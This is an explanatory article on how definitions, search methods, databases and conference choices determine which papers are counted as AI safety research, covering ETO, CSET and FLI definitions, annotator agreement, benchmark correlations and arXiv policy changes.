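# How search methods and boundary choices decide what counts as AI safety research

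## Why AI safety research has no agreed edge

Broadly, AI safety research is work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. It ranges from mathematical theory about machines not yet built to tests of chatbots in everyday use. Several groups have tried to map the field by counting its papers, tracking its growth and identifying its leading topics and institutions, but they first have to decide which papers belong in it.

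Estimates of the share of AI research that concerns safety vary widely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put it at under 1 percent in 2022. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes research-mapping tools, arrived at about 2 percent with data to 2023. For 2026, one count of the papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences gives 8.3 percent. The field did grow in those years, but the differences between these figures do not measure that growth, because each figure counts different papers against a different total. CSET looked for clusters of papers on three technical topics. ETO applied a broad definition to the English-language AI articles in a large merged database. The conference count left out journals, workshops and preprints, and counted fairness research separately.

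### No journal or category settles the matter

ETO said it had to write its own definition of AI safety research because the field had no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what to include. By contrast, someone counting cryptography papers can start with the "Cryptography and Security" category on the preprint server arXiv.

The remark about repositories still holds. In late August 2026, arXiv's page for *Computer Science* listed forty categories, none of them AI safety. The category descriptions split the subject, with robustness, explanation and fairness under machine learning, and computer ethics and public policy under "Computers and Society". Anyone who maps the field by downloading one category gets only part of it, mixed with much unrelated work.

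The remark about journals needs an update. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the new peer-reviewed journal was open for submissions. Its scope is narrow, and the editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were removed from the paper, such as a theorem or a protocol with an analysed guarantee. They decline benchmark papers without review, along with attack and defence results that do not engage with theory, and for now they are unlikely to review work on ethics, governance or societal impacts. Someone who mapped the field by this journal's scope would miss much of what ETO counts, including bias research. The journal does welcome work that connects alignment with moral philosophy, whereas ETO ordinarily leaves out theoretical argument about what fairness or ethics is.

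Conferences have also marked out part of the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave alignment papers their own call and timetable for its 2026 conference. The call identifies some AI safety papers, but there may be others elsewhere in the programme.

Governments have not supplied a standard either. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes a dispute over the scope of the US AI Safety Institute. On a National AI Advisory Committee panel, some speakers worried about expanded definitions of safety, and others replied that nobody could meet safety objectives without a wider scope. Axios reported in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that by February 2025 the United States and Britain were presenting AI safety mainly as a security issue. A narrow reading of safety as security might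 leave out bias in automated decisions. Official definitions that change with the government are poorly suited to counting research consistently over many years.

### The traditions that use the name

Much of the disagreement arises because several research traditions with different histories now share one label. Safety engineers identify hazards in all kinds of engineered systems, estimate how likely each one is, and suggest ways to reduce the total risk. Machine learning researchers brought in robustness, the study of models that generally work well but fail when conditions change or an attacker tampers with the input. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their field grew out of concern about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025)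 traces this line of research from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries into five technical problems. It has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Parts of AI ethics research can also be called AI safety, since researchers who work on biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and misinformation also try to prevent harm from AI.

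In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple rule that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would accept this rule, but argue that in practice researchers often apply a narrower one. Some reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, which treats bias and privacy as marginal. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work that does not use engineering methods, such as proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. These narrower rules also conflict with each other, since Bostrom's theoretical arguments about superintelligent machines are central to the catastrophic view but excluded by the engineering view.

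Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is a selection of published definitions, mission statements and introductory essays. It shows that people use the term in these incompatible ways, but not how many people use it in each. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It reviewed peer-reviewed papers, found work on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, and on that basis disputes the habit of equating AI safety with existential risk. But the restriction to peer-reviewed papers affects the result, because the effective altruism community does a good deal of its thinking elsewhere. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed that community on forums, on forecasting platforms and in prize competitions. A review of journals and conferences will miss most of what people write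 there.

The boundary between AI safety and security is also unsettled. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes reserving "safety" for unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system. Under that definition, research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, would belong to security. CSET places the same research within robustness, one of the three topics it used to map AI safety.

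### How mappers select papers, and how they go wrong

A study's corpus is the set of papers it analyses. A mapper draws the corpus from a sampling frame, which is the list of databases, conferences or institutions that the study could have drawn on. If the frame holds only peer-reviewed work, it leaves out the grey literature (preprints, reports, laboratory web pages and forum posts that have not passed journal or conference review), and no later step can recover what was left out.

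Within the frame, mappers use four main methods, often in combination.

- A keyword search runs a query, which is a logical combination of search terms, over titles, abstracts or keywords and keeps the papers that match.
- Venue selection takes papers from journals or conferences that the mapper has judged to be relevant.
- Citation clustering uses an algorithm to group papers that are densely linked by citations, and the mapper then decides which groups concern safety.
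- A classifier is a model that labels each paper as inside or outside the field, after training on examples or on the instructions of a prompt.

All four include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. Precision is the share of the selected papers that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the method selects. Suppose a database holds 100 relevant papers, and a query selects 120 papers, of which 80 are relevant. The query has wrongly included 40 papers, so its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. It has also missed 20 relevant papers, so its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent.

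Recall and precision together determine how far off a count of the field will be. The number of papers selected equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, which in the example gives 100 × 0.80 ÷ 0.67, or about 120. The count is a fifth too high. A worse query can give a more accurate total. With precision and recall both at 50 percent, it would select exactly 100 papers, but half of them would be wrong. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a map includes the right papers, and a list of leading topics or institutions drawn from such a corpus could be badly wrong.

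Recall is also harder to check than precision. A mapper can estimate precision by reading a sample of the selected papers. To estimate recall, the mapper has to find relevant papers that the method missed, and these may be a few hundred in a database of many thousands.

Both measures depend on which papers a reader counts as "truly" relevant. A second reader who thinks that bias research is not AI safety might find only 50 relevant papers in the same database, 45 of them among the 120 that the query selected. Precision would then drop to 37.5 percent and recall would rise to 90 percent, although the query is the same. Because AI safety has no agreed edge, the difference may reflect another definition rather than one reader's error. A precision score therefore means little until one knows whose definition the checkers applied.

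### Boundary-work

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members read, whom they work with, and which of them the public and politicians regard as experts. Drawing these boundaries is usually called boundary-work, a term from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. He used it for scientists' efforts to credit science with selected characteristics so as to mark some other activity as non-science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain when they do, whereas philosophers had tried for generations to find the feature that separates science from everything else.

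One of his cases is the early nineteenth-century dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh. Phrenologists believed that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull reveal how strong each faculty is. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies then argued successfully that he was not one. Combe believed that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, but the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found it larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. When Hamilton challenged him to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology, Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and he urged his audiences to look at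 nature for themselves.

The anatomists won, and Gieryn describes their victory largely in terms of access to institutions. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely took up their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. A bibliographer who later built a corpus from these institutions' records would find very little phrenology. The count would be accurate, but it would reproduce the anatomists' boundary without any argument for it. Selecting papers by venue carries the same risk in any field where people have fought over the venues.

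Boundary-work need not be dishonest or mistaken. Gieryn rejects the idea that his scientists acted in bad faith, and in the Edinburgh case Hamilton had contrary results to support him. Gieryn's three cases all concern the line between science and something else, though he thought the same style of argument would also serve in disputes between neighbouring specialties. Applying the term to AI safety therefore extends it, and applying it to a search method extends it further, because a query is not an argument made to advance someone's career.

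Showing that a search method does boundary-work requires evidence that the mapper could have drawn another defensible line and that the choice changed who was included. It also requires evidence that somebody with control over money, posts or the chance to be heard in public relied on the result, to the disadvantage of those left out. Disagreement between two maps is not enough, because they may differ only through error or an honest difference of purpose.

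*Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016), a study of arXiv, comes close to this standard. It draws on interviews with the site's founder, Paul Ginsparg, five of its physics moderators, and scientists who had trouble posting papers. Ginsparg had built a classifier that sorted papers by their technical vocabulary to save the moderators time. Papers that fitted no category often turned out to be ones that physicists regarded as fringe work, and Ginsparg came to speak of the tool as a filter for crackpots. Moderators rejected less than 1 percent of physics submissions outright in the year to June 2015, but they could move a paper to "general physics", a category that many physicists assume no serious reader opens. arXiv updated its filters partly from the moderators' decisions, so earlier judgements influenced later ones.

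The study documents a sorting tool, people who used its output, and a category that carried a stigma. Its evidence on the effects of the tool and the stigma is weaker. Reyes-Galindo did not test whether the classifier's scores changed moderators' decisions, and moderators doubted that the scores had much influence. His evidence of stigma comes from interviews and online comments, and he did not follow the later careers of authors whose papers had been moved.

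To make a comparable case against a map of AI safety, a critic would need records of how the map was used, such as a funder screening applicants by a classifier's labels or a legislature choosing witnesses from a list of leading institutions. The critic would also need to calculate who would have appeared under another definition. The mapper's own statements would count as evidence too. ETO tells users to read its safety figures as estimates and concedes that informed people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. This language is much more tentative than that of Edinburgh's anatomists, although users who quote the figures may well omit the warning.

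## Writing a definition that people can apply

A mapper first needs a written definition to guide the choice of search terms, the labeling of papers, and the checking of the finished corpus. A sentence about preventing harm from AI may satisfy a general reader, but an annotator needs a definition precise enough to decide from an abstract whether a paper on encrypted medical records counts.

ETO developed its definition with subject experts at CSET. CSET staff labelled papers with it and refined it over several rounds. ETO then published it with worked examples and rules for common topics.

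### ETO's definition

To count as AI safety research, a paper must be "focused on" making AI systems carry out their "intended functions" in real-world use with as few harmful side effects as possible. This definition reflects the worry that a system may do well in the laboratory and then face different data, different demands or malicious inputs once people use it.

The words "focused on" exclude many papers. Safety must be a paper's main subject, so a short impact statement is not enough to qualify an otherwise unrelated paper. The connection to safety must also be direct. A paper on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably qualify, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than duty-based ethics, and that AI developers should therefore favour it, probably would not. The need for a direct connection also excludes work that improves accuracy or efficiency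 in general, such as a new training algorithm, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

"Intended function" is harder to apply, because developers often do not say what they intend. ETO tells annotators to assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that nobody intends a system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, annotators assume that makers of self-driving cars do not intend to kill people and that makers of credit-scoring systems do not intend to discriminate illegally by race. The definition therefore covers bias research without a separate clause about justice.

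Under ETO's rules, the intent of a system's creator or deployer determines which consequences are side effects. If a government openly built a system to track dissidents, the tracking would be its intended function, so research on preventing that tracking might not count as AI safety research. The definition works best when the people who deploy a system and the people it affects want roughly the same thing.

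Side effects count only if they come directly from a deployed system, so the definition would exclude a paper on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government.

ETO's rules of thumb ordinarily include robustness, explainability, reward specification, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and the testing, monitoring and control of AI systems. They also include governance interventions, user training, better developer practice and other measures outside the system itself, if these may affect its performance or side effects. They ordinarily exclude normative argument about what fairness is, research agendas, studies of AI safety research itself, and work that applies AI to a separate problem such as crime. They also exclude most privacy-preserving machine learning, because ETO treats it as a matter of producing a system's inputs responsibly.

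Public policy research is "less likely" to qualify even when it discusses safety, since it usually aims to change developers' incentives rather than directly address how to build or deploy a safer system. This partly conflicts with the rule that includes governance interventions, and an annotator could reasonably apply either rule to the same paper. When an abstract is unclear, the annotator should answer no.

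ETO describes the definition as broad by design, yet the rule against research agendas would probably exclude even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Technical and catastrophic-risk definitions

CSET's map, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), used the term "AI safety" more narrowly, to refer primarily to technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended AI behaviour. It set aside legal, political and social research. Toner and Acharya looked for work on robustness, interpretability (making the inner workings of models understandable) and reward learning (in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective), but did not present these three areas as the whole field. *Concrete Problems* appeared in a separate group of papers on AI risks and futures, which they described in an appendix and left out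 of their count.

Toner and Acharya restricted the subject to technical work but still had to make judgement calls. They left out papers on "disentanglement", which trains models whose internal features correspond more clearly to real-world concepts. This makes models easier to interpret, but researchers often do it for other reasons. Toner and Acharya kept research on robots that imitate human demonstrations, although much of it did not seem aimed at richer reward functions. They called that decision borderline.

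Organisations concerned with catastrophe use a different definition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research on existential risk, gives one in *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. It covers analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and technical research that could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. Preventing racial discrimination in systems that predict reoffending, or collisions between autonomous vehicles, does not automatically count, but it can qualify if it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. FLI calls the excluded work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. It also uses the name "AI existential safety", so a mapper who treated this text as a definition of all AI safety would be applying it too broadly.

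A definition can also set its threshold of harm below extinction. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers technical research on developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. The authors found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They excluded technical tools for governance and "systemic safety", which tries to make the surroundings of AI systems safer. This narrow technical scope suits their aim of helping funders avoid duplicating what companies already do.

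Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a definition centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk while criticising the priorities behind it. They chose it because companies use it in their own safety frameworks to decide which risks require action. The detailed rules of a definition matter as much as its general statement. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability research if it gave general insight into how models reason, even if it studied toy models. Interpretability became their largest topic, at 35 percent of the safety papers. FLI counts such work only to the extent that it helps analyse whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe. Both definitions concern catastrophe, but they could produce very different counts.

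Silva and Oduro also measured the effect of changing the definition by screening 1,882 papers that an earlier study, *Mind the Gap!*, had classed as safety under a broader one. They classed only 27 percent of these papers as safety, 31 percent as reliability and explanation, and 32 percent as general machine learning. Both studies used language models to label papers, so some of the difference may come from the models. Much of it comes from the rules, because *Mind the Gap!* counted robustness and uncertainty research that Silva and Oduro deliberately put in other categories.

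*AI Safety for Everyone* lists three potential drawbacks of the existential framing beyond its effect on which papers are counted, but does not measure them. The framing may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, give the public too narrow a picture of the subject, and turn people who doubt the existential predictions against safety measures in general.

### Five borderline papers

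Five imaginary papers show how the definitions differ in use.

- A fairness audit tests whether a system for predicting reoffending treats defendants of different races differently.
- A corrigibility proof shows that, under certain assumptions, an AI agent will let its operator correct it or switch it off.
- An image-classifier attack changes a few pixels so that a model misidentifies a photograph.
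- A compute-governance proposal would require a licence for any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power.
- A differential privacy method adds random noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person's data.

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that the organisation or authors gave for that kind of work in their own text. "Inferred" marks an interpretation made for this comparison, which the definition's writers might dispute.

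| Paper | ETO | Toner and Acharya | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit | Yes (stated) | Unclear (inferred) | No, unless part of a plan to reduce existential risk (stated) |
| Corrigibility proof | Probably yes (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) |
| Image-classifier attack | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Probably no (inferred) |
| Compute-governance proposal | Probably no (inferred) | No (stated) | Probably no (inferred) |
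| Differential privacy method | Usually no (stated) | Probably no (inferred) | Probably no (inferred) |

It is unclear whether Toner and Acharya's definition covers the audit. Racial discrimination is presumably unintended behaviour, which fits their general description, but the audit belongs to none of their three areas. The corrigibility proof fits the definitions better. "Corrigibility" is one of Toner and Acharya's search terms, ETO includes alignment and control, and FLI accepts mathematical formalisms that help predict or prevent existential catastrophes. An annotator applying ETO's definition could still reject the proof if its assumptions seemed too remote from any deployed system.

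The compute-governance proposal probably fails all three tests, even if its author wrote it to prevent human extinction. ETO's policy rule counts against it, Toner and Acharya exclude political and legal work, and FLI's text covers technical research and analysis of risks and research priorities. FLI has funded governance research, but through a separate fellowship. The harm-reduction rule that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend would admit the proposal and probably the other four papers. They still exclude work that seeks justice for people harmed by AI, or questions the legitimacy of power, without aiming to reduce harm. An audit written only to support a claim for redress might therefore be excluded.

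### How often two annotators agree

Nine of the fifteen verdicts in the table are inferences, so trained annotators probably won't always agree. ETO tested this. According to its *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the papers, and the two sets of labels matched 75 percent of the time, or on 192 papers, and differed on the other 64.

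This percentage is the raw agreement, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often each annotator said yes. Two people who each pick half the papers at random will agree on about 50 percent of them. If each picks only a tenth at random, they will agree on about 82 percent, nearly always because both said no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

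A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The table below shows three ways two annotators could reach 75 percent agreement on 256 papers.

| | Half relevant | About three in ten relevant | Few relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both say yes | 96 | 48 | 8 |
| Both say no | 96 | 144 | 184 |
| Only annotator A says yes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
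| Only annotator B says yes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Papers chosen by both, as a share of those chosen by either | 60% | 43% | 11% |

In the last column, each annotator says yes to 40 papers, or 15.6 percent. By chance, both would say yes to 2.4 percent of the papers and no to 71.2 percent, so they would agree on 73.6 percent. Their actual agreement is only 1.4 percentage points higher, out of a possible 26.4, so kappa is 0.05. They agree well on which papers are irrelevant but hardly at all on which belong in the corpus.

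ETO gives the percentage agreement but not kappa, which can be estimated roughly. The accuracy scores for the model that ETO later trained imply that about 31 percent of the hand-labelled papers used to test it were relevant. If the 256 papers had a similar mix, and both annotators said yes equally often, kappa was about 0.42, as in the middle column. That is "moderate" on the usual scale (0.41 to 0.60). With two labels and 75 percent raw agreement, kappa cannot exceed about 0.53, so a different mix of labels would not have raised it much.

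Such gaps between raw agreement and kappa occur in practice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether individual comments in scientific reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7 percent of comments by human reviewers, with a kappa of only 0.12, and on 87.6 percent of comments by AI reviewers, with a kappa of 0.47. Silva and Oduro compared two language models that followed the same instructions and found 85 percent agreement on each of two questions. Kappa was 0.70 on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, but 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep the paper in the study. Most of the models' answers to the second question were yes, so chance alone would have produced much of the agreement.

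Kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if the annotators rarely disagree. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable. For the comments by human reviewers, AC1 was 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect" on the same scale where a kappa of 0.12 is "slight". A mapper can avoid arguments over which measure to use by publishing the four counts at the top of the table, from which readers can calculate either one.

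Even a high kappa would show only that the annotators applied the definition consistently, since they could agree perfectly on a definition that most safety researchers would reject. All the annotators in ETO's test worked at the centre that produced the definition, so outsiders with only the written text might have agreed less often.

### Using benchmark scores to draw the line

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a boundary that does not depend on readers' judgment, which is appealing if careful readers disagree about a quarter of the papers. It defines AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities. Ren and colleagues worried that developers could train a larger model, see its scores rise on a "safety" benchmark, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

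They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, and treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

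About half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. The results also did not match the written definitions. Three common bias tests had low correlations with capabilities, so bias research, which FLI does not automatically count as safety research, looks separable. Two tests used in research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, had correlations of 78 and 89 percent, though many alignment researchers regard that work as central. Results varied for attacks on image classifiers. Scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally confusing photographs, had a 97.9 percent correlation with general accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered pixels had a correlation of −41.8 percent.

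The test is of limited use to someone mapping the field because it sorts benchmarks, and most papers are not benchmarks. It can't be applied to a corrigibility proof or a licensing proposal, and Ren and colleagues left out areas such as transparency because they lacked well-established benchmarks. The results can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models, so a paper using it could count as safety research one year and not the next.

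A high correlation also doesn't show whether the work reduces harm. If a dangerous error becomes rarer as models improve, researchers may have good reason to work on something else, but studying that error is still an attempt to prevent harm. Some research also serves both safety and capabilities. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two. They cite training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

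*Frontier Lag* (2026) used the *Safetywashing* audit as a template for checking research claims about what AI systems can do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concluded that improvements in capability and safety appear only partly correlated. The most direct follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether recorded actions by an AI agent were unsafe. It compared R-Judge scores with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation between MMLU and the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised was 0.85 with the first nine models and 0.16 with twenty. On the same twenty, a score that gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71. R-Judge could therefore fall above or below a 40 percent cut-off, depending on the models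 and the scoring method.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic difficulty. After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, they argue that such tests are normative because they assess a model's potential to cause harm. GPT-5 is more knowledgeable and coherent than the much older GPT-2, yet one may judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon. The results in *Safetywashing* fit this. Its three tests of weapons-related knowledge count knowing less as safer, and scores on them fell steeply as capabilities rose. But the researchers had to decide that such knowledge was dangerous before they could score the tests this way.

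## Choosing databases, conferences and reading lists

Someone mapping AI safety research can apply a definition only to the work in their sampling frame, and safety researchers publish in many kinds of places. Kirchner and colleagues collected 6,062 items for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), and only 707 of them, or 12 percent, were full-length papers from arXiv. Another 2,138 were posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and 1,326 came from blogs and personal websites. The rest were 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 full-length manuscripts from outside arXiv, and 23 books.

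That percentage probably exaggerates how much an arXiv search would miss, because a forum post may be a few paragraphs long and a newsletter summary may describe a paper already in the collection. But the search would miss any idea published only on a forum.

Kirchner and colleagues also had to choose between forums. They put 28,259 posts from LessWrong, a larger site with many of the same contributors, in a comparison set with 1,679 papers from adjacent fields and 1,000 from unrelated ones. Where someone posted an argument therefore helped decide whether it counted as alignment research.

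### Merged databases and work in other languages

The broadest frames combine several databases. ETO drew its 2 percent estimate from its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds over 280 million articles from arXiv, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Papers with Code and a commercial service called The Lens. The corpus covers journals, conferences, preprint servers and similar venues, so a robustness paper in an engineering journal can enter the count as easily as an arXiv preprint. It omits unpublished military and commercial research and most forum posts.

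Even a corpus this large has incomplete records. ETO's models classify articles using titles and abstracts, but 51 percent of the articles have no abstract and only 41 percent have one in English. The corpus covers every subject and includes many old articles, so records for recent AI papers are probably more complete. But if a paper has only a title, the models have very little information for classifying it.

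ETO also merges duplicate records and dates each article by the earliest year it finds. It counts a paper that appeared on arXiv in 2023 and at a conference in 2024 under 2023, whereas a conference count would put it in 2024. In a fast-growing field, this difference alone can separate two growth curves by up to a year.

Counts for the latest years can also be too low, because sources need time to add new publications. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, which can make growth seem to slow. Lists of organisations can have the same problem. When a reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought that the growth curves were levelling off, the author pointed out that it was only September and that organisations from later in the year were still missing.

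Language is a more lasting limit, because ETO labels only articles with an English title or abstract. It also misses many Chinese papers that appear only in China-based journals its sources do not hold. Earlier versions of the corpus covered those journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access. Someone comparing an old version with a new one might mistake this loss of access for a decline in Chinese research.

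In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 40 percent of the safety articles had American authors, 19 percent European and 12 percent Chinese. These figures leave out work published only in Chinese. If there were ten such articles for every hundred that ETO counted, including them would raise the Chinese share from 12 to 20 percent and lower the American share from 40 to 36 percent. The number ten is hypothetical, and the real one cannot be estimated from ETO's data.

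Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required every paper to be in English or to come with a full English translation, Feder reported in *Physics Today*. Previously, an English abstract was enough. The change probably has little effect on paper counts, since only 1 percent of submissions were in other languages, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*. Authors may use machine translation if the result is faithful to the original, according to Slator.

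SSRN, a preprint server popular with social scientists and legal scholars, stopped accepting papers in languages other than English on 1 December 2025, even those with an English title or abstract (SSRN help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*). This could affect maps of AI governance research more than maps of technical safety, because legal scholars often write about their own country's law in that country's language.

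### Why arXiv counts are hard to compare over time

arXiv is an obvious frame for technical research. It is free and quick, and it holds papers that conferences have rejected or not yet considered. *The Guardrail*, a website for following AI safety research, collects new arXiv papers every day and uses the language model Gemini 3 Flash to pick out the relevant ones and sort them into ten areas. Anyone who turns such a collection into a yearly count has to assume that arXiv admits papers on roughly the same terms each year. Since late 2025 it has not.

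On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted some at their discretion. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with language models. The Decoder reported that arXiv still welcomed ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology.

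This rule could noticeably affect safety research, because researchers often use position papers and agendas to propose new lines of work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on arXiv in 2016 without prior peer review, and moderators might have rejected it under the new rule. Position papers are also one of the ten areas in *The Guardrail*. If that area shrank after October 2025, a reader could not tell whether researchers were writing fewer such papers or arXiv was accepting fewer.

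In January 2026, arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established author (Gault, 2026). Previously, an academic email address had been enough. Independent researchers without contacts may now be more likely to post on a forum instead. In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references (Gault, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

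On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, in all categories. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv worked out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Avasthi (2026) pointed out in a critical essay that a rejected paper still counts toward the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

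The early figures do not show a fall in submissions. arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In October, the first month of the cap, it received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect. The figures also include rejected submissions, while someone mapping the field can count only the papers that arXiv posts.

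The rapid growth in AI papers also distorts any figure for safety's share of AI research. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. If a mapper finds 300 safety papers among 3,000 in a category, and two years later finds 600 among 18,000, safety research has doubled but its share has fallen from 10 percent to 3.3 percent. If much of the increase consists of thin papers written with AI, the falling share is weak evidence of researchers' priorities.

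Researchers mapping the field can reduce the distortion by removing reviews and position papers from every year and by reporting the number of safety papers as well as their share. They can also compare the result with a source that arXiv's rules do not directly affect, such as conference proceedings.

### Three machine learning conferences

The figure of 8.3 percent for 2026 comes from a frame of this kind. Its authors took all 55,794 papers accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 2019 to 2026, and at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

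- AI safety, meaning frontier safety and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The first class received 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
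| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold while the conferences grew 4.4-fold, so safety's share of papers rose 25-fold. That figure depends heavily on the 2019 count of only nine safety papers. If the model missed five that year, the share rose only about 16-fold. The estimate of growth since 2023 is more reliable because it is based on larger counts. The missing NeurIPS papers should not change the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

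Conference reviewers affect these figures too. The three conferences accept between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, so the count leaves out most of what researchers submit. If reviewers became more willing to accept safety papers after 2023, the share would have risen even if researchers had submitted the same mix as before. Without data on rejected papers, the count cannot distinguish a change in reviewing from a change in submissions.

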